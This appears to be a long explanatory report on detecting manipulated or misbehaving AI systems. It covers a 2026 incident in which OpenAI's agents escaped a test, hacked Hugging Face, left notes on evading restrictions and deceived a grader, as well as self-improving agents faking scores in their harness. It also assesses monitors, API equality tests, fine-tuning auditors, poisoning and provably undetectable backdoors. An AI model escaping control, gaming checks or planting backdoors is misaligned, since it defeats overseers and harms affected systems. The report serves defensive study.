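| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity connected with the package store | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July |

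The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. That is true of the July escape, and Diario TI adds that OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors weren't running on these tests.

But detection was only part of the problem. A more sensitive detector would have produced more alerts, but for people who had not acted on the ones they already had. The first three signals in the table came before the break-in, and staff investigated at least two of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the June alert didn't stop the test. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, yet in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't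 recognise its importance. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* mentions another warning, first reported by Reuters, in which an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around internal restrictions.

When OpenAI reviewed millions of transcripts after the incident, it found that agents in one of the training runs behind the main model had increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the training sometimes rewarded this behaviour.

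### What network monitoring caught

Ordinary security software that doesn't read conversations raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. The first was for an agent scanning the network, and the second was for unusual activity in the accounts connected with the package store. Either would have been suspicious whoever had done it, so the software didn't need information about the agent's intent.

Hugging Face also noticed the attack through its traffic. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report of a talk by Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, describes how the company's security team first saw a large number of simultaneous attempts. Some were clumsy, but the team soon ruled out an ordinary human attacker because there were so many.

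OpenAI's transcript monitors were switched off for these tests, so none of this proves that network monitoring is better than reading transcripts. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, which checks certain actions before an agent takes them, on some of the records. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

Network logs do have an advantage against manipulation. If an attacker has convinced a model that it is doing legitimate security work, its reasoning may look innocent throughout and may convince a reviewer too. But any network scan the model runs still leaves a trace in the logs. The logs also combine traffic from many agents, so a campaign spread over hundreds of transcripts can show up as a single burst of activity.

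However, OpenAI couldn't tell from the logs what was going on. The alert on 19 July contained nothing that linked the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection a day later, when its staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins while responding to the break-in on its own systems.

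Network monitoring also can't detect much when the harm goes through permitted channels. If a hidden instruction makes an office assistant forward an invoice, the message leaves through the company's mail server like any other, but the transcript shows that the employee never asked for it. In the GTG-1002 case, the scans and stolen files crossed the victims' networks, whose logs Anthropic didn't have. An AI company in that position has to rely on transcripts and on account-level measures such as the request rate.

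An operator should also make sure in advance that the model it uses for investigations will analyse hostile material. Hugging Face's usual system used a closed language model, whose safety restrictions blocked analysis of the attack. Wolf said the company tried several models before switching to an open one that it could adapt and run itself.

### Testing the new monitors on an old incident

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from July with its expanded monitoring system switched on. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had acted on an alert that early, they could probably have prevented the break-in. The actual alert that led to the response came on 19 July, at least ten days after the escape.

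The replay is weak evidence about future incidents, though, because OpenAI built the improved system after its staff had closely studied the July transcripts. They already knew about the message board, the search for passwords and the kind of task that led to trouble, so the improved monitor ought to catch the same events. A fairer test would be to freeze the monitor and try it on incidents that its developers had never seen.

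The recorded agents also couldn't react to being watched, and they were fairly easy to read. OpenAI describes them as highly explicit in their chain of thought about trying to deceive the automatic grader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that hides its reasoning is harder to monitor, and so is one that an outsider has deceived, because it has no bad intention to write down.

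Replaying an attack also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert every half hour, whatever the agents did, would have produced the same result. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check of it.

The September event is better evidence because the monitors were running live and nobody knew in advance what they would find. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The June alert had not led to action, but after this one OpenAI paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

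Even so, the event resembled the July escape, the kind of incident OpenAI had just prepared for. There are also very few cases. Even if the replay and the September event count as two independent successes, a monitor that missed 78% of incidents would still catch both about 5% of the time, so these results can't rule out a miss rate that high. The cases also aren't a random sample, because OpenAI may never have learned of incidents the monitor missed.

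How quickly an alert must arrive depends on the speed of the attack. In July, the agents gained administrator access across several groups of machines just under 13 hours after running their first program on one Hugging Face machine, so an alert after half an hour would have left plenty of time to respond. But at two operations a second, an agent can take more than 2,000 actions in the 18 minutes between the September escape and the start of the human review. An office assistant can forward a confidential file in seconds. Reviewing the transcript afterwards can stop it from sending more, but keeping the first file inside the company would require a check before the message is sent.

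## Checking whether the model itself has been changed

An intruder who replaces the weights, or an employee who rewrites the system prompt, changes the deployed model before any conversation starts. An operator can detect such a change exactly by comparing the files in use with the approved ones. A customer who sees only the model's answers has to compare them statistically with those of the approved model. If someone poisoned the model before the operator approved it, neither comparison will reveal it, and the operator has to search the model or its training data for planted behaviour.

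### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, such as one of 256 bits. Changing one weight out of billions produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The operator computes the hash of the weights file when approving the model, and again whenever a machine loads the file. If the strings differ, the file is not the approved one, and the software can refuse to start. The same check works for a system prompt, a configuration file or the program that serves the model.

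An intruder who can replace the weights may be able to replace the stored hash too. A digital signature makes this harder. Whoever approves the model signs the hash with a secret key, and the serving machines hold a matching public key that can verify signatures but not create them. The intruder then has to steal the secret key or alter the verification software.

Hardware attestation protects against altered software. As a machine starts, a protected chip records a hash of each program before the program runs, then signs the list of hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. Another computer compares the list with the approved values and sends no traffic to the machine if any hash doesn't match. The operator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and after the machine has started, an intruder may be able to use a flaw in approved software to take it over.

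These checks avoid the base-rate problem because ordinary traffic can't set them off. False alarms occur mainly when someone makes a legitimate change without registering it. Coverage is a bigger problem, because memory and retrieved documents change every day and so have no fixed reference, and a correct weights file can still run on a badly configured machine. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and mentions requests that went to misconfigured servers, which a hash of the weights alone wouldn't have revealed.

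An exact check also can't show that the approved model was clean. If poisoned training data gave the model a backdoor before anyone signed it, the hash will still match.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, bypassing its review process. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

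The most useful of these measures is the enforced review. If the serving software had accepted only prompts signed by a second person, it would have rejected the altered prompt without judging its content. An AI detector would have needed to determine whether xAI wanted its chatbot to make such remarks, which is much harder. Users noticed the change because the replies were so out of place, but an insider who told a purchasing assistant to favour one supplier might go unnoticed for months.

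*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which Grok's system prompt was altered. Grok's developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Signatures would help against rogue employees, but not against a bad update that the reviewers had approved.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

A customer of an online service can't hash the provider's files, but can test whether the service's answers could come from the same distribution as answers from a trusted copy of the model. The test needs many answers from each, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. The test's false-alarm rate is the chance that it reports a difference between identical models, and its detection rate, or statistical power, is the chance that it reports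 a real difference.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the version that later work builds on. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Let S_rr be the average similarity between two reference answers to the same prompt, S_ss the average between two answers from the service, and S_rs the average between one of each. The test computes

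D = S_rr + S_ss − 2·S_rs,

which is close to zero if both sets come from the same model. If answers within each set agree at 20 positions on average but answers from different sets agree at only 17, D is 6. To find out whether that is more than chance, software can shuffle all the answers into two random piles many times and recompute D. If the original D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the test reports a difference, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

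Gao and colleagues ran this test on models they had compressed or watermarked, using 25 prompts and ten answers to each, and its median detection rate was 77.4%. It nearly always detected a swap to a completely different model. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 31 services running Meta's weights unchanged would produce one or two alerts, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. They were not necessarily manipulation, since providers often store weights less precisely to save money (quantisation).

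That test repeats the same questions, so a dishonest provider could recognise them and route them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending 100 different prompts from real conversations, once each. The customer runs a genuine copy of the model 100 times on every prompt and scores each answer, including the service's, by how high its tokens tend to rank in the copy's list of likely next tokens. If the service runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores. If its scores fall near one end too often, the models differ.

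Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that replaced anywhere from none to all of its answers, and averaged the detection rate over those shares. When the replacement was the same model with a hidden jailbreaking system prompt, the average was 86% to 90%. For models stored with 4 bits per weight it was 39% to 64%, and with 8 bits only 5% to 13%. The test has a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, so an average of 5% is no better than chance. The results for hidden prompts are the most relevant to manipulation, but the prompts tested were blatant. A prompt that favours a supplier would probably change most answers much less.

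Harmless technical differences can also trigger these tests. When Zhu and colleagues moved the same model to another type of graphics processor, their test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and the older test in 8% to 14%. One provider left out the space at the start of each answer, and the older test flagged it every time. After the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

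The rank test needs the model's weights, so it works only for open-weight models. The 2024 test needs only sample answers from a source the customer trusts. A customer can therefore use it to check a reseller of a closed model against the developer's own service, but can't check the developer's service because there is nothing to compare it with. Zhu and colleagues didn't test their method against a provider who knew how it worked.

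### Comparing a service with its own past

Customers who get a closed model directly from its developer can at least find out whether the service has changed since an earlier date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test based on the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. About 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return some of these probabilities on request. The customer sends only the letter "x", asks for one token and records the probabilities. Because these vary slightly between requests, the customer repeats the request until there are ten results, then compares their averages with those from ten earlier requests.

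This simple test had an AUROC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five small models, against 0.670 for the 2024 test. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the older test did so only when half the weights were missing. Running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146. All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This matters for security because an intruder could use LoRA to add unwanted behaviour.

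Testing a service hourly means 8,760 tests a year, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alerts. The test also can't distinguish a planted backdoor from a routine software update, so a customer who gets an alert still has to ask the provider what happened.

Most services return only text, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method for those. The method looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two possible next tokens have nearly the same score. A setting called temperature (T) controls how randomly the model chooses between them. The odds of one token over the other are e^(gap/T), where the gap is the difference in their scores.

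Suppose T is 0.01 and the two tokens have equal scores, so the model picks each half the time. If a change to the weights raises one score by 0.05, the odds become e^5, or about 148 to 1, and the model picks that token 99% of the time. If the scores had initially differed by 2, the same change would have no visible effect. Tiny changes therefore show up on border inputs but, at low temperatures, not on most other prompts.

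To find border inputs, the customer sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and saves those that produce more than one answer. On most commercial services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Later tests resend only the saved prompts. The researchers report accuracy close to that of methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only tests. They tried the method on 131 live services from 34 providers.

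None of these tests needs a prompt related to the change. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and could still detect the difference in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. The tests might therefore detect that a backdoored model has changed even if the customer doesn't know the trigger. That remains a guess, because the benchmark for the two later methods contains fine-tuned, trimmed and randomly disturbed models but none with a planted trigger.

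### When only some answers come from another model

A provider could also send just a tenth of the requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, try to detect this while allowing for the many settings that honest providers use. Their method measures how surprising each answer is to a genuine copy of the model. A token with probability p has a surprise of −log p. If s is a token's surprise, H the surprise the model would expect at that point and V the variance, the score of a whole answer is

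z = Σ(s − H) / √ΣV.

If an honest provider uses an unusual temperature, the scores of all its answers shift together. The software removes most of this shift by finding the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 200 honest answers would contain fewer than one such answer on average. Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose a limit of five to eight such answers so that the software would rarely flag any of those configurations.

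On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and most rates were below 1%. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, a test using 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. A test cost under $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

The method was weakest at detecting a previous release of the same model. It caught the older release 33% of the time in one version of the test and almost never in another, which used long answers from the developer's own platform. In that second version, the detection rate was only 7% even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. A slightly altered copy of the genuine model might be just as hard to detect.

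The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the tester has accounted for every setting an honest provider might use. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition, the method flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of tests. With those settings included, adapted versions of the two earlier reference tests detected none of the main substitutes at a 10% share. The comparison comes from the company that built the new method, so it needs an independent check.

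| Test | What the customer needs | Requests to the service | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test (2024) | Reference answers | 250 | Median 77% for compressed and watermarked models | 5% by design; 8% to 14% on different hardware in a smaller version |
| Rank test (2025) | The model's weights | 100 | 86% to 90% for hidden jailbreaking prompts, 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies | 5% by design; 6% to 9% on different hardware |
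| Probability tracking (2025) | A service that returns probabilities | 10 per check | AUROC 0.915 for small changes | Depends on the threshold |
| Border inputs (2026) | Text answers at low temperature | Usually under 1,500 to set up | Close to methods that use probabilities | Depends on the threshold |
| API-TAIL (2026) | The model's weights | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings with a tenth of answers replaced | At most 6.9% on 26 live services |

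*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official models. According to the study, a pass does not prove that the service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts the customer sent.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

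Some AI companies let customers upload data and fine-tune a model on it. The company has both versions, so it can tell without statistics that the model changed, but it still has to decide whether the change is harmful. A customer can make this hard by uploading examples that each look innocent. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, reproduced eight published attacks of this kind. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets. Asking the fine-tuned models harmful questions also often revealed little, because some misbehaved only when the question contained a trigger or was written in cipher.

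The researchers gave the job to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. It had six tools, which it could use in any order:

- read one training example at a time;
- get a summary of the whole dataset, written by a cheaper model;
- put the same question to the original and the fine-tuned model;
- run a standard set of 330 harmful requests;
- rewrite those requests to suit a suspected attack, for example by adding a trigger, and run them again;
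- write and run small programs, mostly to encode and decode text.

The agent ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. In one audit, it worked out a cipher from three training examples, sent a dangerous question in that cipher to both the original and the fine-tuned model, and decoded the answers. The original model's answer was confused, while the fine-tuned model gave harmful instructions.

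For each set of tools, Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits on each of the eight attacks and each of five harmless jobs, for a total of 160 attack audits and 100 harmless ones. They then calculated the share of attack audits that scored above thresholds chosen to give different false-alarm rates.

| Tools available | Detection at 0% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
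| The same, plus questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adjustable test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus the dataset summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The headline result, the 56.2% in the last row, is fragile because a 1% false-alarm rate means just one of the 100 harmless audits. One or two high scores for harmless jobs probably explain why adding the summary seems to cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%. The last column is steadier, with detection at 58% to 60% for each of the three largest sets of tools. The true false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since the 100 audits covered only five harmless jobs.

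If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were an attack, then with a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 5% of the agent's alerts would be real attacks. A single audit would miss 44% of attacks. The agent is therefore more useful for deciding which jobs a person should examine than for approving or rejecting jobs on its own.

With the full set of tools, the agent detected each attack in at least some audits. It did worst on a model that had learned bad behaviour from lists of numbers produced by another misbehaving model. Reading that dataset doesn't reveal the attack, and when the agent did report an attack, it was often for the wrong reason. It also had trouble with a cipher that hides a message in ordinary-looking poetry.

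Another attack put about ten bad examples among 990 harmless ones. An average audit with the two basic tools takes about 24 steps. Even an agent that spent every step reading a random example would find a bad one only 21% of the time. The summary tool improved detection here because it covers the whole dataset.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. After one harmless fine-tuning job taught the model Kashmiri, it sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. Nobody had attacked the model, but its safeguards were weaker. A company should count this as a false alarm if it is looking for attackers, but not if it wants to avoid releasing weakened models. Egler and colleagues also point out that a skilled enough auditor can jailbreak a normal model and then blame the fine-tuning.

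Detection without any false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4% when another agent read ten audits of the same fine-tuning job and investigated further. The agents used only the training examples and questions to the models. A single audit with those tools cost about $1 and an average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten audits would add less than a tenth to the cost.

The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker could succeed, for instance by placing messages to the auditor in the training data.

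### Finding a behaviour without the training data

An operator who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing agents in roughly that position. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The agent has to identify the behaviour, and asking the model directly doesn't reveal it.

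Several tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent when it had to decide how to use them and interpret the results. The most effective tools used other models to write many varied prompts for the suspect model. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a high score on one type of model is weak evidence of success on another. Because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure false alarms.

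### Reviewing changes to the surrounding software

A harness is the program that connects a model to its tools, memory and tests. Some experimental agents rewrite their own harness to get better results, and a few of the changes only make the results look better. For example, one two-line edit replaces the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it. This isn't manipulation, because no outsider induces it, but an auditor that reads code changes could check a dishonest employee's edits in the same way.

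*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a test built from real changes made by three self-improving agents. GPT-5.6 Sol added pairs of edits to these changes. Both edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one was tampering. In one task, the auditor judged whether an edit the researchers pointed out was tampering. In the other, it had to find the tampering lines itself. For each case, it also had to name the part of the process affected, such as scoring or record-keeping, and the rule broken, such as accurate reporting.

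| Auditor | Marked edits judged correctly | Broken rule named correctly | Tampering edits found | Harmless paired edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 49.5% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 52.3% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 52.3% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 10.1% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 11.1% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B after extra training | 53.5% | 50.7% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

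The first two columns of figures come from the task with marked edits, and the last two come from the search. The best models recognised about nine in ten marked edits but named the broken rule in only about half of the tampering cases. A person who receives such an alert should therefore check the code rather than rely on the explanation.

Extra training made the small Qwen model find far more tampering, but mostly because it flagged nearly everything. If 1% of edits were tampering, about 1% of its alerts would be real, no better than picking edits at random. About 8% of Opus 5's alerts would be real, as would more than half of Gemini 3.7 Flash's, although Flash finds only a quarter of the tampering. These shares are rough because the harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms, and because Wang and colleagues didn't count wrong flags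 elsewhere in the code.

In published records from five AI systems, Luna reported tampering in 18% to 85% of the rounds of changes, depending on the system. Those figures may be much too high. If a round contained ten harmless edits like the ones in the test and Luna's errors were independent, Luna would have a 48% chance of making at least one false finding in that round.

In the two systems with the longest runs, some findings from the first ten rounds remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one has one chance to notice the edit that added such a finding, so operators should also compare the current version with an older one that people have checked thoroughly.

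### Poisoned before approval

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that the number of documents an attacker needs to poison a model was nearly constant across the model sizes they tested. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The main backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It is unknown whether 250 documents would also be enough for much larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

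A few hundred poisoned documents are very hard to find by sampling a large collection. In a hypothetical collection of 100 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 1.2 million, and would still have to recognise the poisoned document. An automated reviewer could read that many, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 1,200 harmless documents.

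An alternative is to search the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that does this. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then searches them for short strings that could be the trigger. It tests each candidate by putting it into prompts. A real trigger tends to draw an unusual share of the model's attention and make the output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance, and it only has to run the model, not retrain it.

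The method requires the weights, so customers of closed models can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, such as a fixed sentence. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code can produce a different program every time, which gives the scanner a weaker signal. A scan that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove that a model is clean, and some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical test.

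## What has been proved about manipulation that no detector can find

Cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can exist for some backdoors and some harmful prompts. A better scanner would normally reduce the doubt that remains when a scan finds nothing, but it couldn't rule these out. Each proof assumes a certain attacker, a certain kind of model and a detector with stated limits, and most of the attacks that operators face today don't meet those conditions.

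### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But a dishonest company could keep a secret key and use it to sell approvals. With the key, it could alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

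Their definition compares an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor. A tester receives a model from one of the two and has to decide which. Let d be the chance that the test flags a backdoored model (its detection rate) and f the chance that it flags an honest one (its false-alarm rate). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|d − f| is negligible.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The difference between how often a test flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the secret key's length. A test that flags 5% of honest models would then flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, no better than picking models at random.

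Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must be as accurate as one without a backdoor, and inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data. The definition covers tests of the model, not observation of what happens after someone uses the key. A transcript will still show a backdoored assistant forwarding confidential files, but a loan wrongly approved because of a backdoor looks like any other approval.

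### Testers who can only send inputs

If a tester can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the weights, a dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The altered model behaves differently only on inputs that carry a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. To find even one input on which the altered and original models disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature.

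The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but the signatures that protect an approved weights file depend on the same assumption, so an operator who relies on them already accepts it.

This result limits what statistical tests can detect when they compare an online service with a reference copy, since they all work by sending inputs. If someone added such a backdoor to a language model, those tests would almost certainly find no difference. A hash check would reveal the change immediately if the operator had approved a clean version first.

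Retraining may not remove the manipulation either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any neural network, making it modestly larger, so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, doesn't change it. They don't claim to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, though.

### Testers who can see the weights

The 2022 proofs cover only small, specialised networks when the tester has the weights and the training data. These networks have one hidden layer of fixed, random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and interferes only with how the random weights are generated.

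The altered numbers look random but contain a pattern that the trainer can exploit. To prove that nobody else can notice it, the researchers show that any efficient test for the pattern would also solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider this problem infeasible even for quantum computers. For a second type of network, the proof relies on how hard it is to find a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables.

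Someone who sees an input altered to trigger this backdoor next to the original can work out the key and use it on any other input. In practice, networks are also trained further after their random start, and the researchers leave open whether the backdoor would survive that training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice-based version, an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more strongly than the backdoor does.

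### Testers with unlimited computing power

The 2022 results would fail against a tester with enough computing power to break the cryptography. Bogdanov and colleagues remove that limit for networks of many layers that meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of fixed random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and it compresses n input values into a smaller number, m.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by more than a limited factor.
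- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Even if the tester can read every weight and has unlimited computing time, its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate (d − f) can't exceed a bound ε. When the first layer compresses n values into m, ε is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For example, compressing 10,000 values into 100 gives an ε of about 0.1, so a tester with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch at most about 11% of the backdoored networks. This is weaker than a guarantee that the difference is negligible, and it is strong only when the first layer compresses the input a great deal.

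The proof works because compression forces many different inputs close together, so even an honestly trained network of this type has pairs of different inputs with almost the same output. A dishonest trainer sets up the network so that they know in advance how to change any input to produce such a pair. A tester with unlimited time could find these pairs by trying every input, but would also find them in honest networks, so finding one does not show whether the trainer was dishonest.

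The other half of Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem is that nobody else can find comparable pairs in a practical amount of time. This half still needs a cryptographic assumption, again that lattice problems are hard. The trainer's advantage grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m.

This backdoor gives the trainer less control than the one in the bank example, because the trainer can make different inputs look alike to the model but can't choose the answer. It could still do harm, for instance by making a system that matches photographs treat two different images as the same. The researchers tried it on a small network for pictures of clothing. They also suggest that an honest trainer could reveal the secret to prove that it trained the model.

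Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, if only because developers train the first layer along with the rest. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result that applies to some language models and holds even when testers can see the weights. It relies on a technique for scrambling programs to hide how they work, but the technique is far too slow for practical use. The result also requires models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs, because otherwise testers could detect the backdoor from the scrambling alone.

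### Attackers who can only poison the training data

In all of these proofs, the attacker trains the model or rewrites it. Someone who plants web pages for a developer to collect as training data has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether such an attacker could still install a trigger rule that defenders can't work out. The trigger rule determines which inputs set off the backdoor. It may be as simple as "contains this phrase", or it may cover an unlimited number of inputs, such as every text in a certain style, in which case defenders could never finish blocking triggers one by one.

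Kaneko proves that poisoning can't give the attacker this advantage. He defines poisoning as an attack in which the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, which specify the response to train for each input. If training on those examples makes the model follow the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers just as accurately. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning. This holds even if the attacker hides a secret key in the rule.

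The theorem assumes that the defender has the weights, knows the training procedure and holds a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, as large as the attacker's. An operator who suspects nothing has no labelled triggers. Kaneko states that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists, so his theorem doesn't prove that poisoning is detectable. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key, control the random numbers or edit the weights.

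He tested the prediction on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 10,000 trigger examples. In the table, the attacker's accuracy measures how well the backdoored model separated new triggers from new harmless inputs, and the defender's measures how well the reconstructed rule did. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
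| The number at one secret position is large | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| A secret key combines the numbers at all positions | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the rule in the second row, the models memorised many of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Kaneko counts that as a failed attack, but the memorised examples might be enough for an attacker who needs only a few prepared triggers.

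In another experiment, the defender started without labelled triggers. A search program proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's outputs provided the labels. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender given correct labels. When it consisted of ten strings that all had to appear, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search program also had access to the sentence the backdoor would produce, which an operator normally wouldn't have.

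### Why ordinary backdoors may still be detectable

A proof that some backdoors escape every efficient test leaves open whether a given backdoor can be detected. Similarly, secure encryption exists, but many coded messages are still easy to read because people use weak codes. A backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable in the sense of one of these theorems only if it is exactly the kind the theorem describes, and planting it requires more control over the model than most attackers have.

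| Result | What the attacker controls | What the tester may use | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, first result | The finished model | Inputs and outputs, with practical computing power | Any classifier |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, second result | The random numbers in training | Weights and training data, with practical computing power | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
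| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers in the first layer | All the weights, with unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet the three conditions |

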